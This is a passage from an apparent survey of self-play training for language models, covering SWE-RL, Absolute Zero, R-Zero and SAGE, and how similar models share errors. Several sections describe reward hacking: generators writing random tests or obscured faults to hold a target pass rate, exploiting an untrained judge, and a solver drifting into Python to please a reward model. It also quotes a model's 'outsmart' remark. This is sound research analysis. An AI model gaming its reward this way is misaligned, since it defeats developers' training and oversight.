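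Before the solver starts, the system runs the code to check the bug. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, and a minimum number must fail with the bug in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The system also restores the changed files one at a time and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes no failing test. A solution always exists, because the original code passes. When the solver fails, its broken repair can become a new task, with a bug that resembles a developer's own mistakes.

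The generator receives −1 if the bug fails these checks and −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it. Otherwise it receives 1 − 1.8p, where p is the solver's pass rate. This gives 0.55 at a pass rate of 25% and 0.1 at 50%. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward on a different scale, so both rank these bugs in the same order.

Sampling discourages bugs that are almost impossible to solve, even though the formula appears to favour them. If a bug has a true pass rate of 1%, the solver will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, and the generator will receive the penalty. Wei and colleagues put the generator's best target at a pass rate of around 20%, and solving the equation for eight attempts gives about 26%.

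Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter coding model's solve rate on real software issues by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model outperformed one trained on the same projects by ordinary reinforcement learning with human-written issue descriptions and tests. When Wei and colleagues just asked the generator for bugs, it produced trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less.

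### How a generator can win without teaching anything

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to open-ended instructions, which have no reference answer. A reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer scored the solver's responses, and the generator's reward was the negative of their average score. Some runs ended in what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code because the reward model scored it highly.

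To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, and the rating is added to both roles' usual reward. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The resulting model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, where an identical model would win a third and tie a third. The win rate was 40.1% without the extra score and 40.9% with ordinary training on an existing set of instructions. The rating seems to have helped more by preventing breakdowns than by improving runs that were already stable.

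A generator can also learn to exploit a judge. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a model to judge whether a search agent's answers were correct. When they stopped training the judge, the generator exploited its weaknesses and the solver stopped improving. Training the judge further on the new questions reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real data late in training helped further.

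Wei and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the game itself. A chess player can win only by playing better, but a generator only has to keep the pass rate at the value that earns it the most reward, and it may be able to do that whatever the solver learns. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random 20% of the time. Banning randomness does not help, because a test can compute a number from the text of the solver's code and use that instead of a random number. If the tests are fixed, the generator can plant a random fault in the program and scramble all the code so that nobody can find it. The generator earns the maximum reward for all of these tasks, but the solver has nothing to learn from them.

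A generator can reach the same dead end by simpler means. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the generator can set multiplication questions, add digits until the pass rate is right, and add more whenever the solver improves. The reward stays high while the solver practises one narrow skill, and eventually the solver stops improving even at that. Chaining easy tasks into one question has the same effect. If the solver gets each of six unrelated sums right 80% of the time, it gets all six right 26% of the time, which is close to the ideal pass rate for the generator.

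This argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues did not observe either strategy in their runs. They add that even a superintelligent generator might not find the random-test trick if it knew nothing about its situation. The measurements in Absolute Zero are mixed. The variety of programs and answers increased during training, which is evidence against the tasks narrowing. But the generator's programs were slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for the same function, and Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a habit of making code look harder than it is.

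Wei and colleagues recommend less self-play. They would base the tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents, and keep the generator close to its original instructions so that it never perfects its strategy. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's language, since two copies of a model can drift away from the way people write.

### The "uh-oh moment" in Absolute Zero

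Zhao and colleagues recorded a different kind of warning sign in a run with Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, while reasoning about a new task before writing it, the model proposed an absurdly convoluted function whose output would be very hard to work out. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying passages from this model.

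The model's instructions explain much of the wording. The model was told to write a program that demands deep reasoning, that a test subject would try to solve it as an IQ test, and that difficulty was one of the criteria. The reward also rose as the solver failed more often. The passage restates the assignment in grandiose terms. It does not show a plan that extends beyond the puzzle, and the model took no harmful action. There is no comparison with the same model before training, so the example cannot show that self-play caused the language.

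It does show that a loop without human-written tasks can produce text its developers did not expect. The automatic checks would not have caught that text, because they test whether a program runs, which packages it uses and whether its output is stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

### What the reward contributed

The systems improved their solvers, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from rewarding the generator for difficulty. In Absolute Zero, leaving the generator role untrained lowered the average score by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the examples of earlier tasks from the generator's prompt lowered it by 3.0 points. Wei and colleagues replaced their reward with one based only on whether the bug was valid, and the solver did almost as well. They argue that a generator can hardly work out what makes a bug difficult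 from "a single number" that is also noisy.

In R-Zero, by contrast, training the generator helped. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.9 in mathematics with a trained generator and 45.0 with an untrained one. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 53.7 and 52.1 respectively. In SPICE, too, the solver improved more slowly when the generator stayed fixed.

Shared weights may explain the difference. In Absolute Zero and Self-Play SWE-RL, the generator and solver are one model, so the generator changes as the solver learns, even without a reward for difficulty. R-Zero's generator is a separate model that changes only when it is trained. Question variety also matters. R-Zero penalizes its generator when questions in a batch share too much wording, and without that penalty the average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, close to the result with no generator training.

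### A number or a trace

Eight attempts can produce only nine different pass rates, which is at most about 3.2 bits of information per question. The first draft of the navigation school question had a pass rate of 100%, so it would earn 0 under three of the four formulas in the table and 0.04 under SPICE's. The generator would have to write many questions, some with their facts on one page and some with them spread across several, to learn from such scores what a single trace showed. *SearchMaster* (2026) calls success rate a coarse signal because it does not show whether a question needed more than a shallow lookup. Later work tried to reward search depth directly.

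What the generator learns from reward feedback carries over to later questions, but the training takes a lot of compute. Self-Play SWE-RL typically used 512 high-end processors per run, 448 of them only to produce attempts. R-Zero needs 80,000 solver answers in each round just to label and filter its questions. The generator also has to keep training as the solver improves, because questions that used to be hard enough may become too easy.

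Trace feedback avoids that drawback, but the generator has to read the traces for every item it revises, and even the best model in SearchAuditor usually failed to diagnose such traces fully. A small model that can learn from a reward may be unable to understand them. Other methods fall in between. Sun and colleagues, for example, train their generator with a reward but also label each earlier question "harder" or "easier" to indicate which way to adjust the next version.

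The two methods also fail in different ways. Under reward feedback, the generator gains from any trick that moves the pass rate towards its target, even if the question is bad. It can write ambiguous questions, use obscure code or exploit an unreliable judge, and repeated updates can reinforce a trick it first found by accident. Trace feedback doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can't reinforce these tricks, but it can still introduce errors into individual items. When the solver's answer differs from the reference answer, the easiest revision is to adopt the solver's answer. If the solver was wrong, both models now agree on a wrong answer.

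## January 2026: SAGE repairs questions from the solver's traces

In January 2026, Xu and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research and New York University presented SAGE (Steerable Agentic Generation with Execution Feedback), which improves multi-hop search questions using only trace feedback. Their paper, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference that March, also tests resampling on the same task, so repairing a failed question can be compared directly with replacing it.

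SAGE searches a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a tool that returns three passages per query. Many similar systems of the time searched the live web through commercial services, which made generation expensive and hard to reproduce. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, acts as both generator and solver, with its extended reasoning turned off.

### Writing the first draft

SAGE gives the generator a random Wikipedia passage and a target number of searches, S, from 3 to 7. The generator searches outwards from the passage, reasoning after each result, and then writes a question, a short reference answer and the steps that connect them. It may use memory to word a query, but the retrieved text must support the answer and every step. The generator's prompt also calls for a question with only one correct answer and discourages "how" and "why" questions. Finding the evidence before writing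 the question is meant to keep the answer faithful to the documents.

Adding S to the prompt did little to lengthen the search. The solver needed 3.2 searches on average when the prompt asked only for a complicated question, and 3.3 when it also gave S. The share of questions on which the solver matched the reference answer at least once fell from 84% to 71%. The averages cover only matched questions, so they may leave out some that needed more searches.

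A much stronger model had a similar problem later in the year. In *GRADS*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used only a prompt to get hard questions from Claude Opus 4.8. These questions were supposed to need a chain of at least eight inferences, but they averaged between 5.2 and 5.6 in three subject areas. A solver scored slightly higher on them than on the medium questions. Their own system builds a graph of facts and counts a link only if the later fact cannot be derived without the earlier one. It then selects a part of the graph with the required depth and writes the question from that.

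The hard questions from this system averaged 9.1 to 11.0 inferences, though each average covers only 20 questions. Solver scores fell with each increase in difficulty in all three areas. Yang and colleagues concede that the same graph defines the difficulty and supplies the material for the questions, but the falling solver scores are separate evidence of difficulty.

### Testing the draft and returning the traces

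SAGE measures a question's difficulty with a solver that sees only the question and attempts it four times (K = 4), with up to 20 searches per attempt. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each final answer with the reference answer. It is instructed not to solve the question itself, so it cannot catch a wrong reference answer.

A question counts as correct if at least one attempt matches, which is pass@4. It counts as difficult enough if the shortest matching attempt used at least S searches. If M is the set of matching attempts and sₖ is the number of searches in attempt k, the question passes both tests when

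M is not empty, and the smallest sₖ among the attempts in M is at least S.

Taking the minimum is a sensible way to find shortcuts, since one quick attempt is enough to expose one. But there are fewer chances to find a short route when a question has one match than when it has four. Questions that the solver rarely matches therefore pass the difficulty test more easily, and a match on them is also weaker evidence that the answer is right. The count includes searches that found nothing useful, so a poor search tool can make a simple question look difficult.

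The solver's instructions also affect the count. They forbid it from using its own knowledge in queries or answers and from guessing names that a question leaves out. An agent without those restrictions might guess a name from memory and skip a search.

If a question fails either test, the generator receives its own trace and one of the solver's. The published algorithm chooses the shortest solver attempt that matched the reference answer, or a random attempt if none matched. Traces from earlier rounds stay in the prompt. For an easy question, the shortest attempt is the most useful because it contains the shortcut. When no attempt matched, the generator cannot tell from one random trace whether the solver's four attempts agreed with each other. If all four gave the same answer, the reference answer may well be wrong, but four different answers point to an ambiguous question or solver errors.

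SAGE has two repair prompts. For an unmatched question, the generator has to explain why the answers differ and then write a correct pair, changing the question, the answer or both. For an easy question, it has to explain how the solver finished so quickly and then rewrite the question so that it takes longer to solve. In both cases it may use only the original passage and documents that either agent has already retrieved. It lists the query, result and supporting document for every planned search. The prompt suggests combining documents from different searches so that no single query can find them all. If a repair is too awkward, the generator may write a new question from the same documents.

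The solver then attempts the revised question four times, and the cycle can run for up to three rounds. At the end, SAGE keeps every question with a match, including those that are still too easy, and discards the rest. Each revision replaces the version before it, so a correct but easy question is lost if its final revision gets no match.

### The book fair question

Xu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about the Ekushey Book Fair, Bangladesh's largest, with S set to 4. The draft asks when the publisher Muktodhara held the book sale that started the fair. The reference answer, 21 February 1972, matches the account in The Daily Star's *The Pioneer Behind Ekushey Book Fair*, which describes how the publisher Chittaranjan Saha laid a mat under a mango tree that day and displayed 33 books. The solver finds the date in two searches on one attempt and three on another. The draft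 names both the publisher and the fair, so a search for either leads almost straight to the answer.

The revised question has the same answer but names neither the book fair nor its pioneer. It asks for the date of the event that grew into a national book fair, and describes the fair's pioneer only as someone who set up a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. The solver has to identify the pioneer, then find the fair and its origin. It reaches the same date in four searches, so the question passes.

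The new wording is also a little less precise. The draft question was about a particular publisher's sale, while the revised one is about the event that became the fair. Some histories trace the fair back to a 1965 display of children's books at Dhaka University. The description of the pioneer points to Saha, but the question could still be ambiguous to a solver that finds those histories.

Other revisions in the paper vary in how much they change the question. One draft asks when the jet engine pioneer Frank Whittle received his knighthood. The revision describes him only as the person whose heritage centre is in a museum next to a former railway museum. It also asks when he retired from the military instead, which changes the answer. Another revision only adds an actor's birthplace to a question about the date of his death. This probably doesn't require another search, but it would help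 identify him if several people fitted the original description.

### Repair compared with resampling

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods over up to three rounds each, using the same solver tests. The last two columns of the table cover only questions with a match.

| Method | Matched at least once | Matched and reached S | Solver's pass rate | Searches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 71% | 18% | 87.4% | 3.3 |
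| Resampling, 1 round | 77% | 27% | 84.5% | 3.8 |
| Resampling, 2 rounds | 81% | 38% | 80.3% | 4.3 |
| Resampling, 3 rounds | 84% | 47% | 80.1% | 4.8 |
| Feedback, 1 round | 77% | 31% | 83.2% | 4.1 |
| Feedback, 2 rounds | 83% | 42% | 80.4% | 4.6 |
| Feedback, 3 rounds | 87% | 50% | 79.5% | 4.9 |

After three rounds, 50% of the questions met both criteria with feedback and 47% did with resampling, up from 18% of the first drafts. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing the questions with a solver and trying again when they failed, while reading the traces added only 3 percentage points.

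Feedback gained its lead over resampling in the first round, when it succeeded on about 16% of the failing questions, compared with 11% for resampling. The rates were about 16% and 15% in the second round, and 14% and 15% in the third. A trace may be most useful for removing an obvious shortcut, such as a name that leads straight to the answer. Questions that still fail after two repairs may have a problem that can't be fixed with the available documents, whereas a new draft can use different ones.

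After three rounds, both methods left 37% of questions too easy, meaning that the solver matched the reference answer but the question fell short of S. Feedback did no better here even though the traces should be particularly good at revealing shortcuts. With feedback, 87% of questions matched and 50% also reached S, compared with 84% and 47% with resampling. The final gap between the methods therefore comes entirely from how often the solver agreed with the reference answer.

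Xu and colleagues don't report margins of error for these percentages or how many questions they are based on. With 1,000 questions per method, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less if both methods used the same passages. Feedback was ahead on this measure after each of the three rounds, but the rounds are cumulative, so they are not independent tests. Its lead is similar in size to the one Gou and colleagues found with CRITIC, which also used search to make its revisions.

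As S rose, first drafts failed more often and the advantage of feedback over resampling grew, probably because a longer plan has more places to go wrong. Suppose each planned search has a 70% chance of being necessary, independently of the others. A plan of three searches then works 34% of the time, and a plan of seven only 8%. Resampling has to get all seven right together, but a repair can keep the parts that worked and change the one that failed. For questions that need only three or four searches, resampling may do just as well.

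Resource use could also decide between redrafting a question and repairing it, but Xu and colleagues compare the two methods only by the number of rounds. A new draft requires up to 20 more searches, while a repair requires none but has to process two or more long traces. The solver's four attempts use about the same resources either way.

### Why the first drafts failed

Of every 100 first drafts, 18 passed both tests, 53 matched but were too easy, and 29 never matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the generator's and solver's traces for each failed draft and assigned a cause to the failure.

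| Too easy | Share | No match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts on the same page | 35% | Solver failed to retrieve the evidence | 54% |
| Question too specific | 31% | Other solver error | 20% |
| One query found several documents | 21% | Generator error | 19% |
| Only superficially complex | 13% | Ambiguous question | 7% |

The book fair draft seems to belong in the "too specific" group, because its names led the solver to the answer. A generator could avoid some of these cases by leaving out names, but it cannot predict the 56% of cases in which the facts were on one page or came up in one search. Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason for using execution traces.

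The classifier attributed 74% of the unmatched questions to solver errors and 19% to generator errors, such as steps with no basis in the documents. By these shares, about 21 in 100 first drafts were sound questions that the solver failed to answer, and fewer than 8 in 100 were unmatched because of a generator error or an ambiguity. These estimates depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash judging its own failures correctly.

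These figures also imply that at least half of the rise in "correct" questions from 71% to 87% came from replacing sound questions that the solver could not answer with questions that it could. The solver's answer matched on 16 more questions in every 100, but at most eight of the unmatched drafts were faulty. The repair prompt encourages replacing sound questions because it calls for a corrected pair whenever the answers differ, with no option to keep the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that later work could check unsolved questions in another way and recover the valid ones.

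### Longer searches are not always harder questions

The questions from three rounds of feedback required 4.9 searches on average, compared with 2.7 for MuSiQue and 3.2 for FRAMES, a small set of multi-hop questions written by people. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nevertheless correct in 79.5% of its attempts at SAGE's questions, compared with 74.3% for FRAMES and 64.4% for MuSiQue. SAGE had already removed questions for which the same model never gave the expected answer, which raised the model's accuracy on those that remained. The results still show that a question can take many searches without being especially hard to answer correctly.

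Xu and colleagues also had Gemini label the reasoning in 100 successful attempts on SAGE's questions and 100 on MuSiQue's. Calculation appeared in 35% of the SAGE attempts and 5% of the MuSiQue ones, and reasoning about time in 32% and 8%. Self-correction, in which the solver notices that a search has failed and tries another query, appeared in 55% and 31%, which suggests that some of the extra searches were second tries at the same step. Two of the types that the paper presents as evidence of variety were less common in the SAGE attempts. Resolving conflicts between sources appeared in 29% of the SAGE attempts and 35% of the MuSiQue ones, and forming a hypothesis in 35% and 40%.

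### Training search agents on the questions

To test whether the data was useful, Xu and colleagues trained two small open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used 20,000 questions that had been through up to two rounds of feedback, after removing any that took fewer than two searches. Only about half of the matched questions at that stage had reached their target S. The researchers trained the models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing a group of attempts as GRPO does. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether an answer earned the reward.

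They trained comparison models in the same way on 20,000 MuSiQue questions. Another team had already trained two further models on 150,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but with a different reward, so MuSiQue is the closer comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SAGE's own test has 300 new questions for each value of S, and the other three tests are external. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants, and the agents took it using Google Search instead of the Wikipedia copy.

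| Model | Training questions | SAGE's test | MuSiQue | FRAMES | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 3B | MuSiQue | 22.4 | 19.4 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 3B | SAGE | 28.5 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| 7B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 29.1 | 18.9 | 26.2 | 14.6 |
| 7B | MuSiQue | 29.6 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 15.6 |
| 7B | SAGE | 38.1 | 22.3 | 32.3 | 24.0 |

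Training on SAGE's questions gave the best result in every column for both models. On SAGE's own test, it beat training on MuSiQue by 6.1 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger, relative gains of 27% and 29%. The test has 1,500 questions, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But the test favours models trained on SAGE's data, because the same generator wrote the training and test questions and the same solver approved them.

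The outside tests are fairer but smaller. On FRAMES, the 7B model beat the best comparison model by 6.1 points, or about 18 questions out of 300. This is the 23% relative gain in the paper's abstract. The 3B model led by about seven questions. On MuSiQue, both models led by less than one point, but the 7B model at least matched a model trained on MuSiQue's own questions. On GAIA, the 7B model answered eight or nine more questions correctly out of about 100.

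Training on SAGE's data helped little on two harder web-search tests. On BrowseComp, whose answers are very hard to find, all three 3B models scored 1.0%, and the 7B model scored 2.6% after training on SAGE's data and 2.1% after training on MuSiQue. On the questions that require search in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist academic questions, the 7B model scored 7.0% with SAGE's data and 8.0% with MuSiQue. The 3B model trained on SAGE's data scored half a point higher than its best rival. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results on the specialist questions to how much Wikipedia differs from advanced science.

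Raising S, the target number of searches, affects agents differently. On SAGE's test, the accuracy of untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash fell with each increase in S, from 80.0% at S = 3 to 37.3% at S = 7. The accuracy of the 7B model trained on SAGE's questions fell from 55.7% at S = 3 to 38.0% at S = 4, then stayed between 35.7% and 38.0% through S = 6.

### More feedback, lower scores

Xu and colleagues then trained the 7B model on four versions of the data, with zero to three rounds of feedback and 20,000 questions in each. The second column shows the Gemini solver's pass rate on the generated questions, so a lower figure means harder data.

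| Rounds of feedback | Solver's pass rate | SAGE's test | FRAMES | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 18.7 |
| One | 83.2 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| Two | 80.4 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Three | 79.5 | 34.1 | 28.1 | 20.9 |

A third round made the questions slightly harder but lowered the trained model's score on every test. On FRAMES, the score fell from 32.3% to 28.1%, below the 29.0% reached with no feedback. Xu and colleagues conclude that harder data is not enough and that difficulty has to be balanced against what the model can learn. Several groups pursued this idea in the summer of 2026.

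That explanation is plausible, but the table gives it only weak support. The third round lowered the Gemini solver's pass rate by less than one point, a surprisingly small change to have lowered the trained model's score by four. The first round lowered the pass rate by more than three points and left the score on SAGE's test unchanged. A question that is only a little harder for Gemini may be much harder for a 7B model, which could explain part of this mismatch. The third round may also have let in more wrong answers, because it gave each failing question four more chances for a match. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce this pattern, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

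The main training results use two rounds, which scored best of the four settings on all three tests. These results come from the same test questions as that comparison, so they may be somewhat better than results on new questions would be.

In the row with no feedback, the 7B model trained on first drafts that had passed only the solver's match test and the two-search minimum. It scored 33.6% on SAGE's test and 29.0% on FRAMES, compared with 29.6% and 25.0% when trained on MuSiQue's questions. Two rounds of repair added another 4.5 and 3.3 points, so roughly half of SAGE's advantage over MuSiQue on these two tests came from the unrepaired drafts. On MuSiQue's own test, the unrepaired drafts did worse than MuSiQue's training questions, and only the repaired data did better.

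The training results show that two rounds of repair produced better data than none, but two rounds of resampling might have done the same, since no model was trained on resampled questions. After two rounds, the solver's results on the two sets of questions were similar, with pass rates of 80.4% and 80.3% and averages of 4.6 and 4.3 searches. The experiments also didn't include a version in which the generator was told only that a question was too easy or had no match, which would show how much the content of the trace adds to the verdict.

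### Gemini in every role

Models from the same family wrote the questions, answered them, judged the matches, classified the errors and decided the reward during training. They also graded the trained agents, although people wrote the reference answers in FRAMES. False agreement is a particular risk because the generator and solver are likely to misread some of the same passages.

The repair step could add to this problem. If the generator adopts a wrong answer from the solver, the same solver makes the next four attempts and is likely to repeat that answer, so the question then counts as correct. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the generator adopted the solver's answer. Unlike Alberti and colleagues in 2019, they also did not have people check a sample of the finished questions. The 87% is therefore a rate of agreement, and the share of reference answers that are true could be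 higher or lower.

The SAGE paper acknowledges that a match between the solver's answer and the generator's "may still admit hallucinated or incorrect content". It calls for better ways to check answers, including for questions that the solver never matched. The solver stays fixed, and the paper suggests training it together with the generator so that the questions can keep improving. All the data came from Wikipedia, and the experiments did not cover GRPO, models above 7 billion parameters, or specialist collections such as legal and scientific texts. SAGE produces only questions and answers, not example searches for an agent to imitate.

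*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a different model, also named Sage. Its pipeline checks each fact by searching and reading pages, and records the sources before writing a question. An independent model then attempts the question and looks for other valid answers, leaked information and shortcuts. Ambiguous or revealing clues go back to the generator with feedback. The generator can consult the recorded facts as it revises the clues, so it has more to rely on than agreement.

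## What agreement between generator and solver proves

SAGE keeps a question when at least one of four solver attempts matches the reference answer. A match makes the reference answer more likely to be right, by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule. That amount depends heavily on how often the solver repeats the generator's mistakes, which a generator-solver loop cannot measure from its own results.

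### How many wrong pairs pass the filter

Let c be the share of generated question-answer pairs whose reference answer is correct. A correct pair passes the filter with probability r, and a wrong pair passes with probability w. Among the pairs that pass, the share with a wrong reference answer is

(1 − c)w / [(1 − c)w + cr].

Under pass@4, a pair fails only if all four attempts miss. If each attempt matches with probability a, the pair passes with probability 1 − (1 − a)⁴.

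In an example with assumed rates, 800 of 1,000 pairs are correct. The solver matches the reference answer of a correct pair in half of its attempts, so r, the share of correct pairs kept, is 93.75%, and the filter keeps 750 of the 800. The first case assumes that the two models' errors are independent and that the solver matches a wrong reference answer only by chance, in 1% of attempts. Then w, the share of wrong pairs kept, is 3.9%, and the filter keeps about 8 of the 200. Filtering reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 1%.

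Now suppose the two models misread some of the same passages. On 60 of the 200 wrong pairs, the solver always gives the generator's wrong answer. The filter keeps all 60, along with about 6 of the other 140, so about 8% of the kept pairs are wrong. The filter still helps, but a correct pair is now only about three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with 24 times when the errors are independent.

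A developer cannot tell from the solver's results which of these situations applies. With independent errors, 758 of the 1,000 pairs pass, and with shared errors about 816 do. A developer who chose between the two pipelines by match rate would pick the one with eight times as many wrong answers. Circular validation fails in this way because the match rate rises both when the generator writes better answers and when the solver shares more of its mistakes.

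Extra attempts also weaken the evidence, because pass@K requires only one attempt to match. If errors are independent and the solver gets 16 attempts per question, nearly every correct pair passes, but so do about 30 of the wrong pairs, which make up 3.6% of the kept set. With 64 attempts, wrong pairs make up about 11%.

### Stricter thresholds and harder questions

An obvious remedy is to require more matches. The table applies five rules to the same 1,000 pairs.

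| Matches required in four attempts | Correct pairs kept | Wrong share, independent errors | Wrong share, 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 750 | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| At least two | 550 | under 0.1% | 9.8% |
| At least three | 250 | practically 0% | 19.4% |
| All four | 50 | practically 0% | 54.5% |
| Exactly one | 200 | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Requiring a second match removes almost every wrong pair if the models' errors are independent, but a stricter rule makes the data worse if they share errors. Requiring three matches discards 500 of the 750 correct pairs that pass@4 would have kept. It also keeps all 60 shared errors, because the solver gives those wrong answers every time.

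The last row represents a pipeline that selects only hard questions. If errors are independent, keeping only pairs with a single match raises the wrong share from 1.0% to 3.7%. When the solver matches a wrong answer by chance, it almost always does so just once, so wrong pairs collect among the questions that look hardest. Developers have a reason to favour these questions, because GRPO gets a training signal only from questions with mixed results.

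This rule appears to work well against shared errors only because the example assumes that the solver repeats them in every attempt. If the solver repeated each of the 60 shared errors in half of its attempts, they would produce the same pattern of matches as correct pairs. The wrong share would then be about 7% to 9% under every rule in the table, and no pass-rate threshold could separate the shared errors from good questions.

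### Correct pairs that the filter discards

Pass@4 also discards 50 correct pairs in the example, an optimistic figure that holds only if every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the solver matches half of the correct pairs in 90% of its attempts and the other half in 10%. Its average is still 50%, but the filter now discards about 262 correct pairs, nearly all of them hard. With the 60 shared errors included, two-thirds of the rejected pairs are then correct. That is close to the 74% of mismatches that Xu and colleagues attributed to the solver.

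Discarding pairs on which the generator and solver disagree adds no errors to the training set, but it limits the set to questions that the solver can answer at least some of the time.

One remedy is to give the solver the generator's documents, as Search Self-Play does before the solver's real attempts. This saves pairs that the solver failed on only because it didn't find the right page. But both models then read the same pages, so a misleading passage can mislead both.

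### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a large scale, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected from random choice |
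|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by choosing answers at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

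Using another company's model as the solver helps only a little. In the Hugging Face data, a pair's agreement on errors averaged 42%. In a regression, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to that agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, agreement averaged 60%, and having the same developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the regression accounted for developer and, where known, architecture and size.

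Applying these figures to a filter also requires knowing how often the solver is wrong when the generator is. If the solver were wrong on 70% of the generator's errors, and gave the same wrong answer in 42.3% of those cases, it would repeat about 30% of the errors. The worked example assumes the same proportion, 60 out of 200. The match is only suggestive, because the 70% is a guess and the leaderboard questions offer a short list of options. Search questions have no such list, so two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer by accident, but a misleading page can still lead both to it.

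Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 83%, CAPA is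 about 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure similarity among 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

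Better models can share fewer errors in total even when their errors are more similar. If two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same answer on 40% of those, they share an error on 12% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 8% and give the same answer on 70% of those, they share an error on 5.6%. However, each of the stronger models is less useful for catching the other's remaining mistakes.

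The same paper tested how similarity between models affects judging and training. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

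In the training experiment, small models labelled data for larger ones across 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger model tended to gain more when the two were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational and that all their similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions.

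Later work found the same pattern in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to shared errors. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have lowered it.

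Many loops use one model as both generator and solver. The closest measurement of how often such a model repeats its own mistakes comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers asked it the question again without showing it its earlier answer, much as a solver attempts a generator's question. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. If a solver repeated 79% of the 200 wrong answers in the worked example, about 18% of the kept pairs would be wrong.

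That rate may be too high for search questions. Some medical questions, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on, have very few possible answers, and the model is given the same picture both times. A solver that runs its own searches may retrieve different pages.

Models that agree on an answer marked wrong may be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models had chosen the same option, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Faulty answer keys may therefore slightly inflate all these measurements, because two models that are both right are counted as sharing an error. If nearly all the different solvers in a generator-solver loop agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, that is a good reason to check the reference.

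### When the generator adopts the solver's answer

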